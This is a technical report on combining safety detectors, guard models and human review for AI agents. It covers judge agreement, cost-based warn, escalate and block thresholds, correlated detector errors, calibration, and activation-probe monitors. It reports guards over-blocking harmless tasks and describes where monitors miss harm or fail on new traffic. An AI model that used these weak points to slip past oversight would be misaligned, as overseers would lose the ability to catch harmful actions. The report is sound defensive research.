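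In the same experiments, AgentDoG, a rival guard model that judges an agent's whole history of actions, cut GPT-5.6-Terra's success on harmless tasks from 50.0% to 25.5%. In one case, it blocked a search for the name of the Zodiac killer. If a developer added AgentDoG to MAS-Guard, MAS-Guard would repeat all of AgentDoG's false blocks because it follows the strictest verdict.

The researchers report no separate results for reflection or confirmation, and they used reflection only in parts of two test sets. It might have helped elsewhere, such as in one case where MAS-Guard blocked a user message because it contained a planted instruction. The block stopped the attack but also ended the user's legitimate research task.

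No users took part, so a request for confirmation stopped the action, as if the user had refused. Real users would approve some harmless actions, which would let some tasks finish. They would probably approve some dangerous ones too, because of approval fatigue.

### How often safety judges disagree

Raw agreement between two safety judges can be misleading when harm is rare. Suppose each judge flags 10% of responses at random. They will agree on 82% of the responses, nearly always because neither flagged them. The kappa scale, on which *RAG-Safety-Bench* compared its judges, corrects for this:

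κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Agreement on 82% of the responses would give a kappa of 0, and agreement on 91% would give 0.5.

*Latent Safety Probes* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared three judges: the small safety classifier Llama Guard 3 and two much larger general-purpose models from the Qwen and Llama families. In each scenario, the judges rated the same 200 responses from a small Llama model.

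| Scenario | Llama Guard and Qwen | Llama Guard and Llama | Qwen and Llama | Mean kappa |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Requests that mix languages | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| Requests disguised to evade safety training | 0.85 | 0.74 | 0.91 | 0.84 |
| Changes of persona | 0.83 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.72 |
| Pressure to agree with the user | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.80 | 0.44 |

In a fifth scenario, every pair scored exactly 1, which Li and colleagues don't count as evidence of independent agreement.

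The judges were unanimous on all but six of the 200 responses, even though kappa was only 0.44. Harmful responses were so rare that a few disagreements pulled kappa down. The published figures are consistent with Llama Guard flagging five responses, Qwen three and Llama two, with only one flagged by all three. In that case, the strictest-verdict rule would flag seven responses, a majority vote two and a unanimity rule one. The study has no usable human labels for these responses, so it can't show which rule is most accurate.

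Agreement can also depend on the length of the conversation. *MUSE* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested how six models respond to harmful requests in text, images, audio and video. GPT-5.2 judged the responses, and the researchers compared its verdicts with those of WildGuard, a smaller classifier from a different model family. On 1,175 single requests, the two agreed 98.3% of the time, with a kappa of 0.65. On 290 responses from longer attacks, agreement fell to 62.1% and kappa to 0.28.

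Most of the gap in kappa came from the judges' different thresholds for calling a response unsafe. Those figures count a response as unsafe only if GPT-5.2 labelled it as full compliance with the harmful request, but WildGuard also flags many partial answers, such as ones framed as fiction. When the researchers counted partial compliance as unsafe too, kappa was 0.56 for single requests and 0.53 for longer attacks. Human annotators also disagreed about full compliance, with a kappa of 0.56 between two people who labelled the same 50 responses.

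These judges answer roughly the same question, whereas MAS-Guard's guards mostly look for different violations. For judges like these, the strictest-verdict rule lets the strictest one decide, even if it is mistaken or applies a policy the operator never chose.

### Disagreement as a level of its own

In *SafeAtlas-VL*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) use disagreement between detectors as information. They built a set of 1.5 million examples for training classifiers to judge images and conversations about images. Three existing classifiers rated each request and response. Qwen3Guard has three possible labels and the other two classifiers have two each, which makes 12 combinations. The researchers sorted these into five levels, and only unanimous verdicts count as core: safe core, safe-leaning disputed, boundary uncertain, unsafe-leaning disputed and unsafe core.

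The researchers ran the classifiers on two older data sets that already had safety labels. They measured how often each combination of verdicts occurred with content labelled unsafe, and grouped combinations with similar rates. When only one classifier objects, the effect of its objection therefore depends on how often that kind of objection occurred with unsafe content in the labelled data, whereas under the strictest-verdict rule it would decide the case.

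Human annotators then compared pairs of examples and chose the riskier one or declared a tie. They reversed the intended order in about 16% of pairs from neighbouring levels and about 6% of pairs two or more levels apart. For images alone, the researchers used two judges and discarded the examples on which the judges disagreed.

SafeAtlas-VL labels content and doesn't decide what an agent may do. An operator could still tie similar levels to responses, for instance by sending disputed actions to a second-stage check or a person. The operator would first need to calibrate the levels on actions like the agent's own. They would also need to estimate the possible damage separately, because a middle level indicates disagreement among the judges rather than moderate harm. For example, a disputed command to delete a production database calls for more caution than a disputed joke.

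### Parallax: strict in one tier, escalation in the others

Fokou (2026), in *PARALLAX*, uses the strictest-verdict rule for only part of the decision. OpenParallax, Fokou's open-source agent, can send a proposed action through four tiers:

1. Written rules allow the action, deny it or pass it on.
2. A set of 37 pattern-matching rules and a trained classifier check the action in parallel, and either can block it. If the classifier suspects an attack with less than 85% confidence, it passes the action on.
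3. A separate language model evaluates the action. By default, it can do this up to 100 times a day.
4. The user decides. If nobody answers within five minutes, the system denies the action.

In the second tier, a weak suspicion leads to a closer look rather than a block. The written rules settle most actions, so most harmless actions never reach a detector that could raise a false alarm.

The classifier can block an action by itself, but it can regularly misclassify harmless file contents and emails as attacks, so operators can exempt those types of action from it. The pattern-matching rules still apply to exempted actions, and the separate language model then evaluates them.

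Fokou tested the system by sending 280 attacks straight to the checks, as if an attacker already controlled the agent. The default configuration blocked 98.9% of them and produced no false alarms, and the most secure configuration blocked them all. This is a demanding test of the checks, but we can't tell from attacks how often the system would refer ordinary work to the user.

Parallax also handles failures differently from MAS-Guard. If a check crashes or times out, Parallax blocks the action, because Fokou considers blocking a legitimate action less serious than letting a harmful one run. Parallax also limits how often it asks the user for approval, so that an attacker can't flood the user with requests until they approve them by reflex.

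The language model in the third tier receives the action and its contents but not the conversation. That reduces its exposure to planted text but would also leave it unable to determine what a user meant by "old branches".

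## Calculating when to warn, escalate or block: a worked example

MAS-Guard and Parallax assign a response to each verdict in advance, without calculating the losses each response would lead to. An operator who can estimate those losses can instead choose the response with the lowest expected loss, which is the average loss over many cases with the same probability of harm.

Researchers in pattern recognition have long considered a third option besides yes and no. Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) describes the best rule for when a system should decline to classify an input. Suppose the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer and c for declining. Under the two-class rule in *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020), the system should decline whenever the probability of the positive class lies between c and 1 − c. If c is 0.2, it declines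 when that probability is between 20% and 80%.

Chow's rule in this form treats both kinds of error as equally bad. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) covers errors with different costs. The system multiplies the cost of each outcome by its probability, adds up the results for each possible decision and picks the decision with the lowest total. Elkan pointed out that a bank can be right to refuse a large card payment that is probably legitimate, because a fraud, though rare, would cost much more than annoying a customer.

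### The four costs

Let p be the probability that an agent's action is harmful. The calculation also needs six numbers, all invented for this example. The unit is a minute of somebody's time, though money would work just as well.

- L = 1,000: the loss if a harmful action runs, about 17 hours of repair work
- B = 20: the cost of blocking a harmless action
- C = 2: the cost of one human review
- k = 0.5: the cost of one warning, mostly the time it takes to read
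- w = 0.5: the share of harm that a warning prevents
- h = 0.9: the reviewer's catch rate, the share of harmful actions the reviewer stops

The example also assumes that the reviewer never refuses a harmless action, and that blocking a harmful one costs nothing.

| Response | Expected cost | With these numbers | When p is 1% |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Allow | pL | 1,000p | 10 |
| Warn | k + p(1 − w)L | 0.5 + 500p | 5.5 |
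| Escalate | C + p(1 − h)L | 2 + 100p | 3 |
| Block | (1 − p)B | 20 − 20p | 19.8 |

At a 1% probability of harm, escalation is cheapest. To find where one response takes over from another, set their costs equal and solve for p:

- allow and warn: p = k / (wL) = 0.1%
- warn and escalate: p = (C − k) / ((h − w)L) = 0.375%
- escalate and block: p = (B − C) / ((1 − h)L + B) = 15%

The operator should therefore allow actions whose probability of harm is below 0.1%, warn from there to 0.375%, escalate up to 15% and block anything above that. All three thresholds are far below 50%. An action just above 15% is harmless about 85% of the time, but blocking it is justified because, if it is harmful, a reviewer has a one in ten chance of letting it through, at a loss of 1,000.

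If the system could only allow or block, the blocking threshold would be B / (B + L), or about 2%. Adding a reliable reviewer raises it to 15%, because most actions between 2% and 15% are harmless and a review can identify them with little effort.

### Two detectors, four combinations

We now add two detectors, X and Y. X is the detector from the first example in this report, with a miss rate of 10% and a false alarm rate of 5%. Y has a miss rate of 20% and a false alarm rate of 2%. One action in 1,000 is harmful. For now, we assume the detectors' errors are independent, which means that once we know whether an action is harmful, X's verdict doesn't help us predict Y's.

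Bayes' rule combines the two verdicts. It is simplest to apply using odds, the number of harmful cases for each harmless one. The odds start at 1 to 999. An alarm from X multiplies them by 0.90 / 0.05 = 18, because X is 18 times as likely to flag a harmful action as a harmless one. An alarm from Y multiplies them by 0.80 / 0.02 = 40. Silence from X multiplies the odds by about 0.11, and silence from Y by about 0.20. If both detectors fire, the odds are 18 × 40 / 999, or about 0.72 to 1, a probability of 42%.

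Here are the same results as counts for 100,000 actions.

| Which detectors fire | Harmful | Harmless | Probability of harm | Cheapest response |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| Neither | 2 | 93,007 | 0.002% | Allow |
| Only X | 18 | 4,895 | 0.37% | Warn |
| Only Y | 8 | 1,898 | 0.42% | Escalate |
| Both | 72 | 100 | 42% | Block |

When X was the only detector, an alarm from it meant a 1.8% chance of a real problem. If Y checks the same action and doesn't flag it, that chance falls to 0.37%, because Y would probably have caught a real problem. So when detectors disagree, a missing alarm can affect the right response as much as an alarm does.

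The two single alarms get different responses, but only by a small margin. By the formula, escalating the "only X" cases would be about 1.5% worse than warning about them. Two responses give nearly equal results close to the boundary between them, so a small error in p does little harm there. But escalating would give the reviewer 4,913 more cases to read. The formula counts two minutes for every review, however many came before it, and doesn't account for the chance that a tired reviewer will take longer and catch less.

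Many systems use a simpler rule, blocking when either detector fires or only when both do. The strictest-verdict rule of Kachuee and colleagues is equivalent to blocking on either alarm if every alarm calls for a block. Blocking on either alarm misses 2% of harmful actions (0.10 × 0.20) and stops 6.9% of harmless ones (1 − 0.95 × 0.98). Blocking only on both misses 28% of harmful actions (1 − 0.90 × 0.80) and stops 0.1% of harmless ones (0.05 × 0.02).

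| Policy | Loss from harm | Cost of responses | Total per 100,000 actions |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Allow everything | 100,000 | 0 | 100,000 |
| Block if either fires | 2,000 | 137,900 | 139,900 |
| Block only if both fire | 28,000 | 2,000 | 30,000 |
| Escalate if either fires | 11,800 | 14,000 | 25,800 |
| Choose by the bands above | 11,800 | 8,300 | 20,100 |

With these numbers, blocking whenever either detector raises an alarm is worse than having no detectors. It prevents 98% of the harm, but it also stops 6,893 harmless actions, losing 20 minutes each time.

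That result depends heavily on B. In Claude Code's auto mode, a false block usually means one retry by the agent, which might take a minute instead of 20. If B is 1, the total for blocking on either alarm falls to about 8,900. Warning and escalation also drop out of the bands, and the operator should allow actions below about 0.1% and block the rest. A system that can recover quickly from false blocks therefore needs much less human involvement.

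### When detectors make the same mistakes

The 42% figure assumes that X and Y are independent. Suppose they keep their individual false alarm rates of 5% and 2%, but both fire on 1% of harmless actions instead of the 0.1% that independence predicts. Both detectors then fire on 72 harmful actions and 999 harmless ones, so the probability of harm when both fire is 6.7% and the right response is to escalate.

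Because more of the false alarms now coincide, fewer harmless actions set off only one detector, so a lone alarm becomes slightly stronger evidence of harm. Shared misses make a lone alarm weaker evidence. The last column below shows the results if 5% of harmful actions get past both detectors, up from 2%, while false alarms stay independent.

| Which detectors fire | Independent errors | Shared false alarms | Shared misses |
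|---|---|---|---|
| Only X | 0.37%, warn | 0.45%, escalate | 0.31%, warn |
| Only Y | 0.42%, escalate | 0.79%, escalate | 0.26%, warn |
| Both | 42%, block | 6.7%, escalate | 43%, block |

When the detectors share false alarms, every alarm should go to the reviewer, whose workload rises from about 1,900 cases to 6,100. The total cost is then about 24,000. If the operator wrongly assumed that the detectors' errors were independent and kept the original responses, the total would be about 35,800, mostly from blocking the 999 harmless actions that both detectors flagged.

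Correlated errors also change how the simple rules compare. When the detectors share false alarms, the false alarm rate falls from 6.9% to 6% for the rule that blocks on either alarm and rises from 0.1% to 1% for the rule that requires both. When they share misses, blocking on either alarm misses 5% of harmful actions instead of 2%, while requiring both misses 25% instead of 28%.

There is good evidence that language models used as detectors tend to miss the same actions. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested a set of 174 pattern-matching rules and four language-model judges on 1,119 labelled agent actions, 560 of which should have been blocked. Two of the judges each missed 10.5% of those 560. If their errors were independent, both would have missed the same action in about 1.1% of cases, but this happened in 5.2%. Pairing one of these judges with the rules worked much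 better. The rules alone missed 13.4%, but the rules and the judge both missed only 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected if their errors were independent.

Yang converted such results into an equivalent number of independent layers. Any two judges were equivalent to only about 1.2 to 1.4 layers when a request for human review counted as a miss, whereas the rules combined with one judge were equivalent to 1.9 to 2.1. Using judges from different companies made little difference. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) offers a possible reason. Across large sets of test questions, models often gave the same wrong answer, and the more accurate the models were, the more their errors coincided.

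Yang's study did not detect a correlation between the failures of rules and judges, but that does not prove they fail independently. The rules missed 52.9% of 87 harmful actions involving cloud services and infrastructure, and a detector that misses half the cases adds limited protection even if its errors are independent. On another research team's set of risky code snippets, the overlap between the rules' misses and the judges' misses was about halfway between what independence would produce and complete overlap. The study also did not include an attacker who adapted to the detectors. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) points out that a real attacker can look for weaknesses that a group of safeguards shares.

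False alarms from different detectors may have a common cause. *PIDS-Bench* (2026) tested prompt injection detectors on harmless text about security. Detectors of every architecture it tested flagged more than 10% of the difficult harmless examples from outside sources, at any threshold that preserved good overall performance. The study's hypothesis is that the detectors respond to vocabulary that is common in attacks but also appears in ordinary security discussions. Two detectors that both learned to rely on this vocabulary would tend to raise false alarms on the same documents.

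An operator can check for shared false alarms without labelling anything, because nearly all traffic is harmless. In the example, if the detectors erred independently, both would flag about 172 of every 100,000 actions. If the log shows that both flagged 1,071, they are probably making the same mistakes. Shared misses are much harder to find because they trigger no alarm.

A detector's own accuracy can therefore be a poor guide to its value, because catching more cases doesn't make the whole system safer if the other detectors already catch them. When Yang added rules for cloud services, the rule set's miss rate fell from 13.9% to 11.1%, counting requests for review as misses, but the new rules caught nothing that any group of three judges had missed.

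### When the reviewer misses most harmful actions

The example so far assumes a reviewer who catches 90% of harmful actions. In Anthropic's experiment with paid testers, people caught only 13.6% of the dangerous commands. If h is 0.136, escalation costs 2 + 864p, while a warning costs 0.5 + 500p. The warning costs less whether or not the action is harmful, so escalation is never the best choice. Elkan calls such an option dominated. The policy is then to allow an action if its probability of harm is below 0.1%, warn if it is between 0.1% and 3.75%, and block if it is higher.

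How good does the reviewer have to be? It isn't enough to prevent more harm than a warning does, because blocking also competes with escalation. Warning and blocking cost the same at p = 3.75%, where each comes to 19.25. Escalation needs to beat them there:

2 + 0.0375 × (1 − h) × 1,000 < 19.25

This requires h above 54%. A reviewer who catches 52% does slightly better than a warning on harmful actions, but when harm is likely enough for that advantage to outweigh the extra burden of review, blocking has a lower expected loss than either.

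If the recipient ignores the warning, w is zero and the expected loss from warning is k + pL, which is always more than the expected loss from allowing the action. With the good reviewer, a warning must prevent at least 22.5% of harm before it can be the response with the lowest expected loss.

A weak reviewer can still be useful if the alternatives are worse. If warnings prevent nothing and the reviewer still catches only 13.6%, escalation again has the lowest expected loss when the probability of harm is between about 1.5% and 2%. In that range, a poor review is better than allowing the action unchecked or blocking so many harmless ones. An operator who wants to drop human review because people catch so little should first check whether the warnings that would replace it prevent more harm.

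The value of a better reviewer also depends on whether the detectors' errors are independent. If they are, replacing a reviewer who catches 13.6% of harmful actions with one who catches 90% saves only about 340 minutes per 100,000 actions, because only eight harmful actions fall into the escalation band. If the detectors share false alarms, as in the previous example, the same improvement saves about 13,500 minutes. Joint alarms are then too weak to justify blocking when a good reviewer is available, but strong enough to require more than a warning when one isn't.

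Real reviewers also refuse some harmless actions. If they refuse 5% of them and each refusal wastes 20 minutes, the average time lost per escalation rises by up to one minute. That moves the boundary between warning and escalating from 0.375% to about 0.62%, and the right response when only Y fires changes from escalating to warning.

Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, derives a stricter rule for when to review data that software has read from documents. In that model, a fixed share r of reviewed items is still wrong after review, however likely an error was beforehand. Review is therefore better than accepting the item unchecked only if the probability of error is above r + C/L. With this example's costs and r at 5%, that threshold is 5.2%. Under the formula above, review is better than allowing from 0.22%, because the formula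 assumes that reviewers leave fewer errors when there were fewer to find. Lonkar's rule suits work in which reviewers introduce new mistakes.

The reviewer's catch rate also affects a detector's measured miss rate. One of Yang's judges let 8 of the 560 harmful actions run and asked for human review of another 47. Its miss rate is 1.4% if reviewers catch all 47 and 9.8% if they catch none. It would be 2.3% with this section's good reviewer and 8.7% with the weak one. Yang found that five of the study's conclusions changed depending on how it counted requests for review.

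### Who sets L and B

The cost of a review is the easiest number to measure. *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026), a study of when to send content moderation decisions to people, multiplied the time that reviewers spent by their hourly rate. L and B require more judgement, and they also depend on the action. Losing a scratch file may cost ten minutes, while losing a production database may cost a year of work. Keeping everything else the same, the two detectors' verdicts would call for these responses:

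| Which detectors fire | L = 10 | L = 1,000 | L = 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | Allow | Allow | Warn |
| Only X | Allow | Warn | Block |
| Only Y | Allow | Escalate | Block |
| Both | Escalate | Block | Block |

A single threshold for all actions is therefore hard to defend, even with excellent detectors. In the branch deletion example, the most useful information might be whether the server has a backup.

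Operators who never write down L and B still choose a ratio between them when they set a threshold. If a system can only allow or block, a threshold of t minimizes expected loss only when L/B equals (1 − t)/t. A threshold of 2% implies that letting a harmful action run is 49 times as bad as blocking a harmless one. A threshold of 50%, which Elkan notes is the implicit setting of standard classifiers, implies that the two mistakes are equally bad, and few operators would agree with that.

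The guard model in *SAFETY SENTRY* (Chen, Hu and Wang, 2026) decides whether to execute an action, ask the user or refuse. Whoever deploys it can adjust the threshold between executing and asking. Chen, Hu and Wang suggest that a health records system might ask before nearly every change, while a personal notepad could let routine edits through. The boundary for refusing is fixed to set a minimum level of safety. This protects against careless settings, but if users approve almost everything, the deployer can't compensate by making the guard refuse more often.

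The penalties assigned to each kind of error can also determine a study's conclusions. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, set a penalty of 1 for a false alarm and 50 for letting the most dangerous kind of action run. On 125 mostly difficult agent actions, escalating almost everything gave the lowest penalty. Turan says that the 50 was a chosen value and that a less extreme ratio would change the result. Asking people what the ratio should be may not produce a single answer. When Turan had a language model label the same actions in the role of different reviewers, the cautious reviewer called 45 actions safe and the pragmatic one called 87 safe.

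The person who sets L may not be the one who suffers the loss. A user waiting for an agent notices every false block straight away, which gives them a reason to set L too low, and the colleague whose branch disappears has no say in the settings. A company that wants its agent to seem fast has a similar incentive. Lonkar recommends that the people responsible for the business and for its risks agree on the losses through a documented process, and that they fix acceptance limits before anyone examines the test results. This makes it harder to adjust the numbers afterwards to suit a preferred policy, though it doesn't guarantee that they are fair.

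Even honest estimates can be wrong if the same thing is counted twice. Elkan advises measuring every cost from the same starting point. Suppose a completed action is worth 5 minutes to the user and a false block causes 15 minutes of extra work. If a completed action counts as zero, B is 20. If the operator has already credited allowed actions with a gain of 5, B should be 15, because otherwise the lost benefit is counted twice.

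### Why badly calibrated scores undermine the method

The expected-cost rule needs a probability, but a detector's score often isn't one. A score is calibrated if, among all the actions that receive a score of 10%, about 10% are harmful. The detectors in PIDS-Bench scored some harmless security text as near-certain injection attacks. If those scores were treated as probabilities, the rule would block the text for any realistic choice of L and B.

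A common error is to use a detector's probabilities without adjusting them for the base rate of harm. If half the detector's training examples were harmful, its probabilities will be far too high for traffic in which one action in 1,000 is harmful. This is fairly easy to fix with Elkan's formula, which effectively replaces the odds of harm in the training data with the odds in real traffic. A score of 90% becomes 0.9%, and the response with the lowest expected loss changes from blocking to escalating. The correction assumes that only the proportion of harmful cases has changed, and that the harmful and harmless cases themselves look the same as in training.

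A detector's error rates often change from one kind of traffic to another. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) measured how often injection detectors flag different kinds of harmless text. One of them, ProtectAI v2, flagged 0.5% of web pages and 1.2% of emails, but 30.1% of the tool results in one agent benchmark and 66.9% in another. If X's true false alarm rate were 30% instead of the 5% used in the calculation, a joint alarm would imply a 10.7% probability of harm, so the operator should escalate instead of blocking. An alarm from X alone would imply 0.06%, low enough to ignore. Even a tested threshold may not keep its error rates on new traffic, a problem that *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) examines.

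A detector with a low average calibration error can still be too inaccurate for deciding when to warn or escalate. Sandoval and Topcu (2026), in *Regime-Conditional Verification*, train small probes that use a safety classifier's internal activity to estimate how likely its verdict is to break the operator's own policy. They train separate probes for "safe" and "unsafe" verdicts, because a wrong "safe" verdict misses harm and a wrong "unsafe" verdict blocks something harmless. The estimates differ from the observed rates by 1.1 to 1.4 percentage points on average, which is a good result for data sets in which harm is common. In this example, however, the boundaries for warning and escalating are at 0.1% and 0.375%, so an error of one point could move an action across both. When harm is as rare as it is here, even a useless detector that gave every action a probability of zero would have an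 average calibration error of only 0.1 points.

In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) consider a simpler case with only two options, acting or asking a person who is always right. They prove that a constant bias in the probabilities always raises the expected loss, and that a larger bias raises it more. They also trained a small language model to apply the rule of minimizing expected loss to predictions such as whether a hotel guest would cancel. When they gave the model the likely accuracy of its prediction, it made the best choice almost every time. Without that information, it used a made-up figure, typically 75% to 85%, and still did the arithmetic correctly. The share of correct choices fell to between 48% and 68% in cases where a mistake counted four times as much as asking.

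The rule needs only the right probability band for each action, not an exact probability. For example, actions with a 20% and a 90% chance of harm get the same response. When a classifier ranks cases well but gives extreme probabilities, as classifiers that assume independence tend to do, Elkan suggests leaving the scores as they are and finding by experiment which score corresponds to each boundary. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best results when the probabilities contain errors, and that separate thresholds for each class can do better.

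Finding those scores still requires labelled examples, and harmful ones are scarce. Among the example's 100,000 actions, only eight harmful ones set off Y alone. If there had happened to be six, the estimated probability of harm would fall from 0.42% to 0.32%, and the response with the lowest expected loss would change from escalating to warning.

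## From a good score to a usable alarm: an audit of agent monitors

The calculation above took each detector's error rates as given, but an operator must choose a threshold using a limited set of test cases. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, an October 2026 audit by Xueping Gao of Alibaba Cloud, examines this problem for activation probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal state. These probes add little computing time and can raise an alarm before the agent acts.

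### What AUROC measures

Researchers usually rate probes by AUROC, which here measures how often a harmful case ranks above a harmless one. AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, but an operator has to pick one, usually one that produces few false alarms.

Suppose 6% of harmless cases score higher than every harmful case, and the other 94% score lower than every harmful case. The AUROC is 0.94, which looks excellent. But a threshold that flags 5% of harmless cases catches no harmful ones, because they all score below it. If the operator lowers the threshold to just below the lowest harmful score, it catches every harmful case and flags 6% of harmless ones.

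*Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) reports a real example that is almost as extreme. The paper tested detectors of jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get past a model's safety training. One detector had an AUROC of 0.94 on a family of attacks on a Llama 2 model. It caught 11% of the attacks at a threshold that flagged 5.4% of harmless prompts, and all of them at one that flagged 7.6%.

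### The four settings

Gao tested monitors on four tasks:

- Models Under Pressure: recognising inputs that describe high-stakes situations
- LASR: predicting whether a small Llama model will refuse a request
- AgentDojo: predicting whether an agent that has just read a planted instruction will carry it out
- ST-WebAgentBench: predicting whether an agent working in a web browser will fail its task

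Each task had one monitor that used only text and other visible information, and another that also used a probe. Gao set thresholds meant to keep false alarms below 5% and 10%, then fixed them before measuring results on the test cases.

| Setting and monitor | AUROC | Caught at 5% limit | Actual false alarms | Caught at 10% limit | Actual false alarms |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| High-stakes inputs, text only | 0.940 | 37.8% | 0.3% | 66.6% | 5.0% |
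| High-stakes inputs, with probe | 0.957 | 64.2% | 0.7% | 74.2% | 2.3% |
| Refusals, text only | 0.899 | 61.3% | 4.7% | 74.1% | 11.8% |
| Refusals, with probe | 0.935 | 71.9% | 2.4% | 78.2% | 9.1% |
| AgentDojo, text only | 0.786 | 5.3% | 2.7% | 57.9% | 20.0% |
| AgentDojo, with probe | 0.799 | 2.6% | 0% | 57.9% | 20.0% |
| ST-WebAgentBench, text only | 0.850 | No threshold | – | No threshold | – |
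| ST-WebAgentBench, with probe | 0.871 | No threshold | – | No threshold | – |

Probes clearly helped in the first two settings. On high-stakes inputs, adding the probe raised the AUROC by less than 0.02 but increased the share of cases caught at the 5% limit by 26 percentage points. Large improvements, like failures, may therefore not show up in AUROC. At the 10% limit the gain was about eight points, which could be due to chance. On refusals the gains were smaller, 11 points at the 5% limit and 4 at the 10% limit, but both were statistically reliable. No monitor caught 80% of cases at both limits, the standard Gao had set in advance for this project.

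On AgentDojo, Gao ran the agent up to ten times on each case. Of the 82 test cases, 75 had at least one safe attempt and 38 had at least one in which the agent did what the attacker wanted. A case counts as a false alarm if the monitor flagged at least one of its safe attempts.

A secondary probe, which averaged the model's internal state over the whole request, had the best AUROC on AgentDojo, at 0.92 for single attempts. However, it detected none of the 38 harmful cases at the threshold locked for 5% false alarms, and only four at the 10% threshold.

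The main AgentDojo monitors had a different problem. Their thresholds were set for a 10% false alarm rate but produced rates of 18.7% to 20.0%. Gao calculated that a rate of 18.7% or higher would occur less than 0.2% of the time if the test cases resembled the cases used to set the threshold, so the two sets probably differed in a way that affected the false alarm rate.

The ST-WebAgentBench test set alone had 2,237 scored browser actions, but many came from variants of the same task, so they were not independent. Gao had only 23 independent harmless cases for setting thresholds, too few for either limit. The monitors therefore raised no alarms, which Gao reports as an abstention, not a false alarm rate of zero.

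An experiment on the refusal data suggests that developers can lose performance by optimizing for AUROC. When Gao trained a probe to do well at low false alarm rates, its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but at the 10% limit it caught more cases (81.1% instead of 77.8%) with fewer false alarms. Gao had already seen the test results by then, and a similar attempt at the 5% limit made detection worse, so the method is worth trying but hasn't been shown to work in general.

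### How false alarms add up over a run

The earlier figures for false alarms over long runs come from a simple formula. If the false alarm rate per step is p, a harmless step passes without an alarm with probability 1 − p. If the errors are independent, n harmless steps all pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of at least one false alarm is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each step has a 5% false alarm rate and false alarms are independent, the chance of at least one in a 10-step run is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40.1%. To keep the rate for the whole run at 5%, the operator would need a false alarm rate of about 0.5% per step.

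Errors in the same run are rarely independent. The share of harmless runs with a false alarm stays at 5% if those runs trigger one at every step, but reaches 50% if no run triggers more than one. An operator therefore can't tell from the per-step rate alone how many runs will be interrupted.

Raghav (2026), in *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second*, measured the difference in simulations where one agent holds a secret, such as an access token, and another presses for it over as many as 20 rounds. A probe reads the first agent's internal state before each reply or tool call. With a threshold set to flag 5% of harmless calls, the probe caught 31 of 38 leaks from a Qwen model. But a typical run without a leak had 23 calls, and 59% of such runs had at least one false alarm. Independent errors at the 5% rate would have produced a false alarm in 69% of them.

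The solution is to set the threshold using whole runs. The operator takes the highest score from each harmless run and chooses a threshold that few of those scores exceed. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) does this for a model's output, so a safe answer counts as one false alarm however many times the monitor flags it. But when Raghav raised the probe's threshold until only about one harmless run in twenty triggered an alarm, the probe caught 21% of leaking calls instead of 82%.

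### How many harmless cases a threshold needs

Suppose an operator scores m independent harmless cases and sets the threshold at the highest score among them. The true false alarm rate can be above 5% only if none of the m cases came from the top 5% of harmless scores. Each case avoids that top 5% with probability 0.95, so all of them do with probability 0.95ᵐ. For 95% confidence, this has to be at most 0.05:

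m ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(0.95) = 58.4

The operator therefore needs at least 59 independent harmless cases. The same formula gives these minimums for other limits:

| Limit on false alarms | Harmless cases needed for 95% confidence |
|---:|---:|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

If the limit applies to whole runs, each case has to be a run. Ten steps from one run don't count as ten cases.

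This method is older than language model monitors. Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, derived a general version that also covers thresholds below the highest harmless score. They showed that simply picking the threshold that flags 5% of the harmless cases in the sample is unreliable, because the true rate is about as likely to be above 5% as below it. In 1,000 simulated data sets, only about half of the thresholds chosen this way kept the true rate within 5%.

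A threshold set with the minimum number of cases is also stricter than it needs to be. For high-stakes inputs, Gao had 69 harmless cases, so the 5% threshold had to be set at the highest score among them. On the test set, the monitor with the probe flagged only 0.7% of harmless inputs. A larger sample would probably have justified a lower threshold, which would have caught more high-stakes inputs. In the refusal setting, which had 372 harmless requests, the threshold could be set at the twelfth-highest score.

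Schirmer and colleagues also consider a weaker guarantee, under which the false alarm rate stays within the limit on average over many samples. By their formula, 19 harmless cases are enough for a 5% limit. But an operator has only one sample, and a threshold set at the highest of 19 scores has a 38% chance of flagging more than 5% of harmless cases in the long run. That risk may be acceptable if an alarm only adds a notice to a log, but it makes the threshold a poor basis for blocking.

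None of these sample sizes guarantees that the detector catches anything, because a detector that never raises an alarm can meet the requirement.

### Thresholds often fail on new traffic

The 59-case rule assumes that harmless cases in use come from the same distribution as the sample. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) shows how much false alarms can increase when they don't. The study's threshold for a text-similarity check produced no false alarms on 192 harmless replies from either of two models. If those replies had been independent samples of the later traffic, the true false-alarm rate would almost certainly have been below 2%. When the request templates and source formats changed, the check flagged 7.8% of one model's harmless replies and 35.9% of the other's.

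Test prompts written by researchers may be especially misleading. Tehabsim and colleagues set thresholds for 5% false alarms on a curated set of instructions, then applied them to messages from real chatbot users. One detector flagged between 11.6% and 27.2% of the harmless messages, depending on the model it monitored. Setting the thresholds on real messages brought the false alarm rate back to about 5% but reduced detection. For a simple probe on the Vicuna model, the average share of attacks caught fell from 76.5% to 40.3%, so much of its apparent strength had come from a threshold that was too low for real traffic.

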